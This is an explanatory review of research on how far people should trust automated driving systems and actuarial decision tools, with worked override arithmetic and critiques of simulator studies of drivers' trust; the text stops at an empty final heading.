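# Trust in automated and standardized decision procedures: evidence from highly automated driving and its bearing on actuarial tools

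## What does it mean to trust a decision procedure the right amount?

Human-factors psychologists, who study how people work with machines, research trust in automation to learn why people rely too heavily on some automated systems and leave others switched off, and what harm each habit does. Those who study automated cars repeatedly claim that automation reaches its full potential only when people's trust in it is calibrated, meaning that they trust it as much as its abilities warrant and no more. A driver who trusts the car too little keeps driving manually on stretches where the car would drive more safely, while one who trusts it too much stops paying attention where the car needs help.

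A procedure's potential benefit is what it could achieve if people relied on it appropriately, and its realised benefit is what it achieves given how people actually rely on it. If an automated driving system would crash half as often as a car's owner, but the owner never switches it on, its potential benefit is large and its realised benefit is zero.

The same reasoning applies to actuarial tools, which combine recorded facts by a fixed rule into a score or a probability. Courts, clinics, child welfare agencies and employers use them. The alternative is professional judgement, in which a trained person weighs the case without a fixed rule. (The older literature calls this "clinical" judgement even outside clinics.) When a professional uses a tool, someone still has to decide what to do with its output, and the benefit depends partly on that decision.

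In the driving case, someone on a motorway switches on a system that steers, accelerates and brakes, then starts a film on the car's screen. Some kilometres later the car reaches roadworks that lie outside the conditions it was built for. It issues a take-over request, which tells the driver to resume control, and the driver has a limited time to look up, make sense of the traffic and start driving. Such systems exist. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes technology that drives in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. According to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the first version of the United Nations regulation for these systems allows up to 60 km/h in a single lane, and a later version allows 130 km/h and lane changes. The regulation, from the UN Economic Commission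 for Europe (UNECE), also requires the car to suspend the film as soon as the take-over request begins.

In a hypothetical actuarial example, a judge uses a one-page form to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The form assigns points for a few recorded facts, such as the defendant's age, earlier missed court dates and any other pending charge. A printed table converts the total into a probability that the defendant will fail to return to court, and a cut-off converts that probability into an indication to release or detain. The judge may follow the indication or override it. The form is kept simple to make the arithmetic later in the report easier. Unlike the car, which keeps steering until the driver steps in, the form has no effect if the judge ignores it.

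### The levels of driving automation

How much a driver should trust a car depends on which tasks remain with the driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an automotive engineering standard, defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by the roles of the human, the automation and the rest of the vehicle. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes what these levels require of the person in the driver's seat. Up to Level 2, that person is driving at all times, bears full responsibility, and must supervise constantly even while the car steers and brakes. From Level 3 upwards, the car drives while the feature is on. A Level 3 driver may look away from the road but must "be available to take over upon request", as the American road-safety regulator puts it in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, and must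 do so within a reasonable time. Level 4 needs no driver within set conditions, and Level 5 needs none anywhere that a trained person could drive.

The names cause trouble. In 2010 a project group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute settled on a vocabulary of its own, which Gasser, Arzt and colleagues set out in *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*. In that vocabulary "high automation" means that the driver need not monitor the system permanently and gets a prompt, with sufficient lead time, to take over. Their example is a "motorway chauffeur". SAE calls the same arrangement "conditional" and keeps the word "high" for Level 4. The German Road Safety Council stuck to the German usage in a resolution, DVR's *Highly automated driving* (2015), and simulator studies of trust, several of them from German laboratories, often do so too. A "highly automated" car in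 those studies is a Level 3 car. The two vocabularies line up roughly like this:

| Level | SAE name | What the person must do | Example | Nearest German term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive | Blind-spot warning | Driver only |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive and supervise the feature | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead | Assisted |
| 2 | Partial | Drive and supervise the feature | Adaptive cruise control together with lane centring | Partial automation |
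| 3 | Conditional | Take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur | High automation |
| 4 | High | Nothing, within set conditions | Driverless taxi in a restricted area | Full automation |
| 5 | Full | Nothing | Driverless taxi almost anywhere | Driverless |

A driving automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another. The level also describes the role the design assigns to the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, who is still the driver but is neglecting that role.

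Walker and colleagues argue that the dangerous kind of error changes with the level of automation. At the lower levels, the worry is too much trust, because a driver who stops supervising a Level 2 car removes its only safeguard. At Levels 4 and 5, passengers have few duties to neglect, and the more likely but less serious problem is that people don't use a capable system. Level 3 has drawn particular research interest because drivers are allowed to stop paying attention but may then have to start again.

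A limit is a boundary that the designers know about, such as a motorway exit, and the car can announce it ahead of time. A malfunction is an unexpected failure inside the conditions for which the designers built the system, such as a sensor dropping out on a clear, straight road. In their definition of high automation, Gasser and colleagues assume that the system recognises all of its limits, but they concede that it cannot bring the car to a minimal-risk state from every starting point. A driver who trusts a Level 3 car is therefore trusting it both to drive and to give notice when it can't.

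### Trust and reliance

Most of this research uses the definition from a review article, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust in this sense applies only when the outcome is uncertain, could hurt the person, and bears on one of their goals. The driver at 130 km/h meets all three conditions. The judge meets them more loosely, since the people most exposed to a bad decision are the defendant and the public.

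It is also questionable whether a paper form is an "agent". Lee and See define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. A scoring form transforms information, although "actively" is a stretch. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, which matter a great deal to trust between people, but reply that it embodies its designers' intentions. That reply applies at least as well to a form as to a car.

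Other writers had defined trust as an expectation about what someone will do, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See organize these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in that chain, and reliance is the behaviour of depending on the system. A driver might believe that the car keeps its lane well, feel comfortable with it and mean to use it, but still drive manually because the next exit is two minutes away and switching the system on isn't worth the trouble. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance. So people tend to rely on what they trust, but a questionnaire about trust can't replace a record of what they did. Lee and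 See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people were readier to neglect an automated aid than a human one, although they said they preferred the automated aid.

Professional rules tend to address behaviour rather than attitudes such as trust. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) reviewed the New York court system's rules and guidelines on artificial intelligence in legal work and found that the documents that impose duties do not invoke trust. They require lawyers to understand what a tool can do and to check its output. Williams finds this unsurprising, since law regulates conduct.

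Lee and See group the grounds on which trust should rest under performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it, process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation, and purpose is why its designers made it. For the judge's form, performance would be its record of correct predictions, and process would be the list of points, which anyone can read. Its purpose would be to predict missed court dates, so using it to predict violence would fall outside that purpose, however good its record. Trust based on several of these grounds tends to be sturdier than trust based on one.

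### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. The goal is calibrated trust, but Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still aim for maximum trust whatever the technology.

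Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. They use "disuse" for neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted its autopilot and failed to take manual control as it flew them into a crash. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours without anyone intervening before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

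Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people around it. Abuse can itself produce misuse and disuse. The term is useful because talk of a user's miscalibrated trust makes it easy to blame the user for every failure.

In their account of disuse, people commonly stop using automation because of false alarms, which often occur because nobody considered how rare the event is when setting the alarm's sensitivity. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 hours, and an alarm catches practically every fault but also sounds in 2 of every 100 fault-free hours. Over 1,000 hours it sounds about 21 times, and one of those alarms is real. The alarm is right in 98% of hours but wrong about 20 of the 21 times it sounds. An operator who has learned to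 ignore it is right about most individual alarms, though ignoring the one real fault may still be a disaster. The same arithmetic applies to any procedure that flags rare events. Both figures measure the procedure's accuracy, and a person could calibrate their trust to either.

### Resolution and specificity

Lee and See saw that matching trust to capability on the whole leaves a good deal out, and they added two further tests.

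Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between different levels of capability. Suppose a driver is 80% confident in a car whatever the weather. The car copes with 95% of situations in dry weather and 65% in heavy rain, and it rains half the time. The driver's trust matches the car's ability on average, but it is too low in dry weather and too high in rain. In Lee and See's terms, a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust, here a single point.

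Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a driver trusts the car's lane keeping and its overtaking to different degrees. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust changes as conditions change from minute to minute, while less specific trust reflects only long-term changes. The conditions that affect the judge's form don't change by the minute, but a change in the law or in local policing could leave its points out of date, and a judge with temporally specific trust would adjust their trust in response.

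People who readily trust automation can still be good at judging when it deserves trust. Lee and See discuss an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who had measured people's general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent people detected 53.4% of failures, against 18.7% for the others, although one would expect them to miss more. Lee and See suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances. They present this as a possibility that needs investigation, and a result from one condition of one experiment can't support much more.

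It is hard to test whether trust is calibrated to a system's capability because the two are measured in different units. Questionnaires record trust as, say, five out of seven, while engineers record capability as failures per thousand kilometres, and there is no way to convert one into the other. Walker and colleagues observe that researchers on automated driving more often assess calibration by judgement than quantify it. Behaviour is easier to count. Williams points out that appropriate reliance on a given tool for a given task can be described by how often the user accepts correct output and how often the user rejects incorrect output. Williams is writing about generative tools for legal drafting, but the two rates apply to any procedure whose outputs turn out right or wrong.

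### A worked example

In this example, a judge must predict whether each of 100 defendants will return to court, and a form gives its own prediction for each. The form is right in 80 cases, and a judge working without it is right in 70. These figures are invented and are not estimates of how accurate real actuarial tools are. The example also assumes that someone later learns the correct answer in every case, which real courts cannot do for the people they detain.

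Judge Hale accepts 90% of the form's right outputs and 70% of its wrong ones. Judge Ortiz accepts 95% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. With only two options, overriding the form always changes a wrong answer to the right one or a right answer to the wrong one.

| Out of 100 cases | Judge Hale | Judge Ortiz |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right output | 72 | 76 |
| Overrides a right output | 8 | 4 |
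| Accepts a wrong output | 14 | 8 |
| Overrides a wrong output | 6 | 12 |
| Decisions that are right | 72 + 6 = 78 | 76 + 12 = 88 |

In general, if the tool is right with probability $p$, and the user accepts a share $a$ of its right outputs and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, the share of right decisions is

$$pa + (1-p)(1-b).$$

Judge Hale decides 78 of 100 cases correctly. That is better than a judge without the form would do, but a clerk who copied the form's indication into the record would get 80 right. Judge Ortiz gets 88 right. Yet the two judges accept the form about equally often, Hale in 86 cases and Ortiz in 84, so a measure of reliance alone would miss the difference in their accuracy.

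The clerk complicates the claim about calibrated trust. Accepting every output of a tool that errs one time in five looks like overtrust, but the clerk still scores higher than Judge Hale. Trust that matches a tool's average accuracy reflects how good the tool is overall, but it isn't enough to decide which outputs to refuse. Suppose a user takes "as much trust as it deserves" to mean accepting 80% of the outputs of a tool that is right 80% of the time. Choosing at random among 100 outputs, the user would accept 64 of the right ones and override 4 of the wrong ones, for a score of 68, which is worse than if they had never seen the form. To know which 20 outputs to refuse, the user needs something like Lee and See's resolution.

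### When an override helps

The table also yields a rule. Start from the clerk's 80. Every override of a wrong output adds one right decision, and every override of a right output takes one away, so the user's gain over the tool alone is

$$(1-p)(1-b) - p(1-a).$$

If all errors are equally bad, overrides help exactly when more than half of them are right. Judge Hale makes 14 overrides, of which 6 are right (43%), and ends up with two fewer correct decisions than if she had always followed the tool. Judge Ortiz makes 16, of which 12 are right (75%), and ends up with eight more.

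Someone less accurate than the tool will find this hard to achieve by following their own view. Out of 100 cases, a judge alone is wrong in 30 and the form in 20. If both are wrong in $k$ cases, the judge is right against the form in $20 - k$ cases and wrong against it in $30 - k$. Whatever $k$ is, the judge is wrong in ten more of the disagreements than the form is. A judge who overrides the form at every disagreement therefore loses its whole advantage and gets only 70 cases right, the same as without it.

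The judge can still add something by choosing when to override the form. Suppose the form and the judge err independently, so that $k$ is 6. They disagree in 38 cases, and the judge is right in 14 of these. If the two judges override only where their own view differs from the form's, Hale overrides in 6 of the 14 cases where the judge is right and 8 of the 24 where the form is right, which is barely selective. Ortiz overrides in 12 of the 14 and 4 of the 24. A judge who chose perfectly would reach 94 correct decisions, because in the other six cases the judge and the form are both wrong and no disagreement prompts a second look.

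Perfect appropriate reliance in the strict sense would score 100, but only a user who already knew the answers could achieve it. For this judge with this form, 94 is a more realistic ceiling, which makes the potential benefit a gain of 24 over working alone. Hale achieves 8 of those 24 and Ortiz 18. The ceiling depends on how much the judge's errors differ from the form's. If the judge's 30 errors included all 20 of the form's, the ceiling would fall to 80 and the best policy would be to copy the form every time.

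### When errors cost different amounts

The more-than-half rule assumes that one error is as bad as another. Few judges believe this about a wrong release and a needless detention, and no driver believes it about a crash and a moment's unnecessary steering. Let $r$ be the cost of the error that an override removes when it is right, and $m$ the cost of the error that it makes when it is mistaken. If the override has probability $q$ of being right, it is worth making when $qr > (1-q)m$, that is, when

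$$q > \frac{m}{m+r}.$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for overriding is again one half. If a court instead regards a wrong release as three times as bad as a needless detention, a judge is justified in overriding a "release" indication when more than 25% sure of being right, but a "detain" indication only when more than 75% sure. Any single threshold between these would be too high for the first kind of override and too low for the second.

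A judge's overrides can reduce the total harm from errors while also reducing the number of right decisions. Suppose all 20 of the form's errors are wrong releases, at three units of harm each, and all of Judge Hale's mistaken overrides are needless detentions, at one unit each. The form alone does 60 units of harm. With Hale in charge, the total is 14 × 3 + 8 = 50, although the number of right decisions drops from 80 to 78. If instead the form's errors are all needless detentions and Hale's are all wrong releases, the form alone does 20 units of harm, and the total with Hale is 14 + 8 × 3 = 38. Whether Hale uses the form well therefore depends on the three-to-one ratio, which is a value judgement that can't be settled by counting right and wrong decisions.

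On the motorway, failing to intervene can do far more harm than intervening needlessly. If a crash is a thousand times worse than a needless intervention, stepping in is justified once the chance that the car has gone wrong exceeds about one in a thousand. A driver who takes the wheel a hundred times without cause may therefore be acting sensibly, provided that taking the wheel is itself safe. When there are more than two options, the chance that the procedure is wrong is no longer enough to decide whether to override it, because an override can replace one wrong answer with another. If all errors are equally bad, overriding improves decisions when more overrides reach the right answer than abandon it.

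To trust a tool the right amount, a person needs to know how often it fails, how bad the failures are, and how likely somebody is to catch them before they do harm. Williams takes these three factors from risk analysis and finds that existing studies of artificial intelligence in legal work cover only how often tools fail, and only for particular tools at single points in time.

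## How does trust in an automated car form, fall and recover?

New owners of an automated car don't get figures on how often it fails or how badly, so they have to work that out from what other people tell them and from how the car behaves on the road. Psychologists at Ulm University in Germany proposed a model of this process for highly automated driving (Level 3) and tested parts of it in two simulator experiments.

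### A loop of expectation and experience

The Ulm model combines Lee and See's account with a later one by Hoff and Bashir, who separated the trust people bring to a system from the trust they acquire by using it. Before the first drive, people pick up information from advertising, manuals and acquaintances. This information and their general readiness to trust machines produce an expectation that the researchers call initial learned trust.

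Once the car is driving, the person compares its behaviour and displays with what they expected. This changes their beliefs about how reliable, predictable and competent the car is, and their trust changes with those beliefs. The updated trust, called dynamic learned trust, becomes the expectation for the next manoeuvre. Personality and existing attitudes affect how the person interprets the evidence at every stage.

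Trust should therefore grow while the car works as hoped, drop when the car does something the driver did not expect, and recover if the car then works normally. A driver who already expects a particular fault should lose less trust when it happens.

In their review, Walker and colleagues add the driver's behaviour to the loop. Trust influences whether drivers switch the system on, and someone who distrusts the car and leaves it off never sees how it performs, so they get no evidence that could change their mind. High trust can also be a problem, because drivers who are busy with a film or a game can't observe the car, and the review counts such activities as a possible barrier to calibration.

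### One malfunction in 23 miles

For their first experiment, the Ulm researchers recruited 31 people at the university, who were 24 years old on average and had little experience of driver assistance. The simulated car could drive on a motorway and overtake by itself. While it did so, the drivers played Tetris on a tablet. A good score could win a prize, but a crash or traffic violation reset the score to zero.

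The main drive covered 23 miles and included seven automatic overtaking manoeuvres. After each one, the experimenters paused the simulation and asked drivers to rate their trust from 1 to 7. Every driver received a take-over request after the second manoeuvre and another near the end. For 16 of them, the car also malfunctioned before the fourth rating. It gave an alarm, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. For the other 15, it overtook again.

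Among drivers whose car never malfunctioned, average trust rose from 4.88 just before the drive to 5.72 after the seventh manoeuvre. The first take-over request lowered trust only briefly. The average across all 31 drivers fell from 5.52 to 5.28, then returned to 5.52 after the next manoeuvre.

The malfunction had a larger effect. Trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after one more manoeuvre. By the seventh manoeuvre, the drivers who had seen the malfunction averaged 5.99 and the others 5.72, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small.

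The second take-over request had a more lasting effect. In the group without a malfunction, trust dropped from 5.72 to 5.12, and then to 5.02 once the car was driving again. In the other group, it dropped from 5.99 to 5.80 and then to 5.50. The first group's immediate loss of 0.60 is almost as large as the 0.63 drop that the malfunction had caused, although a take-over request is part of the design. The researchers suggest that people expect automation to be nearly flawless, so any reminder of its limits disappoints them. But a timely request is also evidence that the car gives notice, which is half of what a Level 3 driver must trust it to do.

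It is too early to conclude that repeated requests wear trust down. After the second request, the researchers took only two ratings, one while people were driving manually and one once the car was driving again. Most ratings used five items about trust, but a few, including the last one and the one straight after the malfunction, used seven items and came with further questions about the car. The researchers suspect that the longer questionnaires made people more critical, because trust also dipped slightly at the fourth rating in some groups that had seen no malfunction.

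Other evidence points the opposite way. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers went through three take-overs in twenty minutes. Afterwards they thought less of the car's safety advantages but trusted it more.

### Telling drivers what can go wrong

The second Ulm experiment, with 47 people in four groups, tested the prediction about expected faults. The researchers removed the take-over requests, replaced Tetris with Angry Birds, and added a beep every minute that drivers had to answer by looking at the road and touching the wheel. Half the drivers experienced a malfunction.

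Within each half, the experimenters warned some drivers beforehand that large white reflecting surfaces, such as the side of a truck, can confuse the sensors, and that the car may then stop itself safely. These drivers also experienced a malfunction and a stop during practice. The unwarned drivers heard only that the car had a safe mode.

This table shows average trust in both experiments around the malfunction. Groups without a malfunction rated their trust at the same points.

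| Group | Drivers | Before | At the malfunction point | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 15 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, unwarned | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, warned | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Second experiment, no malfunction, unwarned | 13 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
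| Second experiment, no malfunction, warned | 11 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

The dip in trust after the malfunction was statistically significant among unwarned drivers (p = 0.039, meaning chance alone would produce a dip this clear about 4 times in 100) but not among warned drivers (p = 0.199). The researchers conclude that transparent information prevents the loss of trust.

That conclusion goes further than the tests support. One group's dip can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the two dips hardly differ. To show that the warning made a difference, the researchers needed to compare the dips directly. Their design allowed this, but they don't report the comparison.

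The published figures allow a rough version of it. For each group, let

$$D = T_{\text{before}} + T_{\text{after}} - 2\,T_{\text{at}},$$

which is zero if trust stays level and grows with the depth of the dip. The researchers' own tests for a dip rest on this quantity. It comes to 0.89 for the unwarned drivers and 0.24 for the warned ones, and the reported test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.37 and 0.18. The difference between the groups is then 0.65 with a standard error of about 0.41, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.14. So the data lean towards the warning having helped, but they are also compatible with its having done nothing. The same calculation for the first experiment compares a dip of 1.31 with one of 0.38 and gives a p-value of about 0.04. The effect of the malfunction itself therefore survives a direct comparison, though not by much.

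The warning also combined an explanation with a rehearsal. In the first experiment, every driver had rehearsed a malfunction without hearing a reason for it, and trust still fell by 0.63. The explanation may therefore have more effect than the rehearsal, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Warning drivers about the faults lowered their trust little, if at all. Just before the main drive, trust averaged 5.19 among warned drivers and 5.33 among unwarned ones, which is reassuring for manufacturers who worry about frightening customers. These ratings don't measure whether advance information also helps people rely on a system at the right moments.

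Leaving a system's faults out of its description seems to be a poor long-term strategy. In an experiment on adaptive cruise control, 51 drivers were divided into three groups, which read either a realistic description that covered all potential failures, an idealised one that mentioned none, or a wrong one. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on how drivers learn to use such systems, reports that idealised descriptions raised trust only at first, and that unexpected limitations then steadily lowered it.

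According to the thesis, even drivers who started with a wrong understanding moved towards a realistic one with experience, but the more mental effort this took, the lower their trust and acceptance. This steady decline looks different from the quick recovery in Ulm. A likely reason is that the Ulm drivers experienced a malfunction only once.

### Whether trust came back to the right level

The Ulm researchers assume that automation reaches its full potential only with calibrated trust. Their experiments could not confirm this, because they measured what drivers reported about trust and related beliefs, but not how drivers relied on the car or any benefit such as fewer crashes. They also did not compare trust with a known failure rate.

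The results don't settle whether the recovery of trust was calibration. By the last manoeuvre, drivers whose car had broken down trusted it about as much as drivers whose car had not. If trust tracked the car's record, the first group should arguably have trusted it less. But those drivers had also seen the car handle a fault by stopping safely, which is also relevant to how much they should trust it.

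Laplace's rule of succession is a simple benchmark for trust. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimated chance of success next time is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. A driver who applied the rule to overtaking would estimate the car's chance of success at 4/5, or 80%, after three flawless manoeuvres. A failure on the fourth would lower the estimate to 4/6, or 67%, and a success on the fifth would raise it only to 5/7, or 71%. The driver would need four successes after the failure to get back to 80%. In general, after a failure that follows $k$ successes, it takes $k+1$ further successes to return the estimate to its level before the failure.

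The Ulm drivers' trust returned to its old level after one. Trust ratings are not probabilities, and the drivers also had practice drives to judge from, so this doesn't show that they trusted the car too much. But a fast recovery alone doesn't show that trust is well calibrated.

The steady rise in trust when nothing went wrong poses a similar problem. The simulated car was equally capable throughout the drive, so if the final rating of 5.72 was right, the initial 4.88 was too low. It is reasonable to want people's trust to match the evidence they have seen so far, and that evidence did grow during the drive, but no one can say what rating it justified.

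The Ulm data partly support the model's link between beliefs and trust. In both experiments the researchers correlated trust with ratings of the car's reliability, predictability and competence, and 22 of 24 correlations were significant. But people rated their beliefs and their trust in the same sitting, so the correlations could also arise if people formed an overall impression and answered every question from it.

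### Rain, swerving and what drivers did about it

A later experiment, *How Can I Trust You* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), recorded behaviour as well as ratings. Forty people aged 19 to 52 took three drives of about 15 minutes on the same simulated 33 km of motorway. They had little or no experience of automated driving, and the researchers told them nothing about the system's limits. The car had Level 3 automation, so participants could watch YouTube on a tablet while it drove, but the researchers told them they remained responsible for safety. Eight times per drive, when prompted over an intercom, they rated their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

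The first drive was a low-risk one, with sunshine and a reliable car. On the second, heavy rain cut visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers said that half of the participants' pay depended on how well the drive went. (They paid everyone in full in the end.)

| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
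| Times the driver took manual control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were large and statistically significant, although the figures for manual control and gaze come from fewer people (34 and 33, judging by the reported degrees of freedom). Reported trust and two kinds of reliance moved together, as the feedback model predicts. The experiment did not test whether this extra caution prevents collisions.

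Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. It was sensible for trust to fall, but the experiment has no standard for how far it should have fallen. It also changed several things at once, so the data can't show whether trust fell mainly because of the surroundings (rain), a fault in the car's driving (swerving) or the money.

Every participant also drove the low-risk condition first. The researchers argue that this order worked against their result, because trust usually grows with use and should have been higher on the second drive. That is reasonable, but a car that swerves in the rain may look worse to someone who has just spent 15 minutes in one that drove perfectly. Still, the gap of nearly two points is more than twice the growth in trust that the Ulm drivers showed over seven manoeuvres, so the fixed order is unlikely to account for all of it.

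On the third drive the automation failed twice, and each time the car swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early for half the drivers, at around 4 and 9 km, and late for the other half, at around 22 and 27 km.

In the early group, trust dropped significantly after the first failure. It was already rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended and kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings. Drivers watched the road more when the failure began and went back to the video afterwards. Their gaze returned to normal about as quickly as it had changed, while trust took longer to rebuild than to fall.

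The researchers explain this through the driver's mental model, which is the driver's understanding of how the system works and why. A surprising failure contradicts that understanding immediately, but drivers need time to form a new one that accounts for the failure. The experiment didn't measure mental models, so this explanation remains a proposal.

The researchers regard the slow rebuilding of trust as a drawback, because in the meantime drivers neither enjoy their free time nor get the safety benefits of automation. That view assumes that trust should have returned sooner. But the car had left its lane twice in about five kilometres, so drivers had good reason to be careful, and they couldn't have known that it wouldn't swerve a third time.

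### Early and late failures

Researchers had disagreed about whether a failure does more damage to trust at the beginning of use or later. One earlier study asked about trust once, at the end, and found late failures worse. Another added up ratings made along the way and found early failures worse. Ebinger and colleagues trace the disagreement to these methods. People asked at the end still have a late failure fresh in mind. The summed ratings cover the whole recovery after an early failure but little of it after a late one, because the trial ends too soon.

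They avoided both problems by comparing ratings just before and just after a failure. They expected early failures to reduce trust more, because less experienced drivers would understand them less well. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant.

With 20 drivers in each group, this result is imprecise. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval in which a late failure could have lowered trust by anywhere from 12 percentage points less to 19 points more than an early one. This does not show that timing makes no difference, but a large difference is unlikely.

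Under Laplace's rule, a failure after one success lowers the estimated chance of success by 25%, while a failure after ten successes lowers it by only 8%. These drivers lost about a third of their trust whether the failure came early or late, so a long clean record seems to have hardly reduced the loss. That may be reasonable if one fault makes another more likely soon afterward, as with a dirty sensor, because the last few minutes then matter more than the previous half hour.

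### When researchers know how good the system is

When researchers set the system's accuracy themselves, they can at least see whether trust changes with it. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, had 30 people, mostly students, ride a simulated car through fog towards a junction 16 times each. At the junction, the system reported whether it had detected anyone ahead and suggested driving on or braking. The driver had seven seconds to choose. The system was always right for one group of ten, right in 75% of cases for the second group, and right in 50% for the third.

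Average trust on a 5-point scale was 4.05, 3.40 and 3.09 respectively. The order is correct, but the range is narrow, so the drivers' trust had poor resolution in Lee and See's terms. A system that is right half the time in a choice between two options is no more informative than a coin toss, yet its average score was slightly above the middle of the scale.

The drivers' behavior matched the system much better than their trust ratings did. The three groups followed its suggestion in 100%, 76% and 52% of cases, and drivers made the right choice in 98% of all trials because they could usually see the junction for themselves. From the trust ratings alone, one would have guessed that the third group relied on the system far more than it did.

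The same experiment varied how the screen described the system before each drive. The middle group, for example, read that the system had either a "relatively high" chance of success or a "relatively low" chance of failure. The wording made no significant difference (3.47 for the positive version, 3.56 for the negative).

Li and colleagues also report that drivers trusted the system more in events built around false alarms, where it may warn of a pedestrian who isn't there, than in events built around misses, where it may overlook one. This finding needs caution because they print the same test statistic for this difference, which they call significant, as for the wording, which they call non-significant, so at least one figure must be a misprint. They also describe false-alarm events inconsistently. In one passage the junction is empty, and in another a wrong choice ends in a collision with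 a pedestrian.

All the significance tests in the experiment treat the 480 ratings as independent, although they come from 30 people, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The effect of reliability is large enough that it would probably remain significant if the tests accounted for this, but the smaller effects might not.

### The range of situations

Simulator drives also cover only the early part of how a driver's trust develops. The whole first Ulm experiment took 75 minutes, including paperwork. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the manual and then drove a car equipped with it ten times over two months on real roads. Their trust rose at first and levelled off after the fifth session, or 185 km and 3.5 hours of driving.

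In the road study, drivers also tended to forget limits of the system that they had read about but never encountered. For example, a driver might read in the manual that the car can't detect motorcycles, then go two months without coming up behind one. By then the driver's trust is stable, but they may have forgotten the warning. Trust can therefore stay stable while drivers come to know less about where the system fails.

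Walker and colleagues therefore argue in their review that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations in which a driver has been able to judge the car, rather than by hours or kilometres. Someone who has watched a car follow the same wide motorway curve a hundred times is still inexperienced. They also suspect that rare, unexpected situations affect trust more strongly and for longer than familiar ones, and they call for more research on this. They add that most studies use simulators, for about two hours per person, and that drivers in a simulator lack the vulnerability that is part of the definition of trust.

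The Dutch road study by Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues measured trust separately for twelve driving situations. None of the 106 participants, all employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry, had been in a Level 2 car before. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, and also rode as a passenger, in two of the study's Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo models. Before the drive, just after it and two weeks later, they rated on a 5-point scale how much they trusted a Level 2 car to handle each situation without their taking over.

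Trust in the cars' ability to keep their distance and stay in lane in ordinary traffic, which they did well, rose from 4.21 to 4.62. Trust in their handling of motorway curves fell from 3.63 to 2.81. The cars occasionally failed to follow tight curves, and most participants had experienced this themselves. Trust in their handling of a deer crossing the road, which none of them could detect, fell from 2.69 to 2.20. These separate ratings are better evidence of calibration than a single overall rating would be, because trust moved in different directions for different abilities of the same cars.

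Direct experience can't explain all of these changes. Nobody met a deer, and trust also fell for heavy rain and night driving, which nobody encountered either. An expert in the front passenger seat explained what the car could do, so some of the learning probably came from the explanation. The study had no group that only heard the expert or only drove.

The calibration was also incomplete. After driving the cars, participants still gave a car that can't detect deer a rating of 2.20 for handling them, when it should have received 1, the lowest rating.

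## Does a driver's trust change what the driver does?

Too much trust endangers a driver only if it changes what the driver does. Researchers usually picture a chain in which a driver who trusts the car watches the road less, notices trouble later and takes the wheel later. That leaves less time and space to brake or steer, and some drivers crash. Drivers who trust a good system too little leave it off or interrupt it.

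### Raising and lowering trust on purpose

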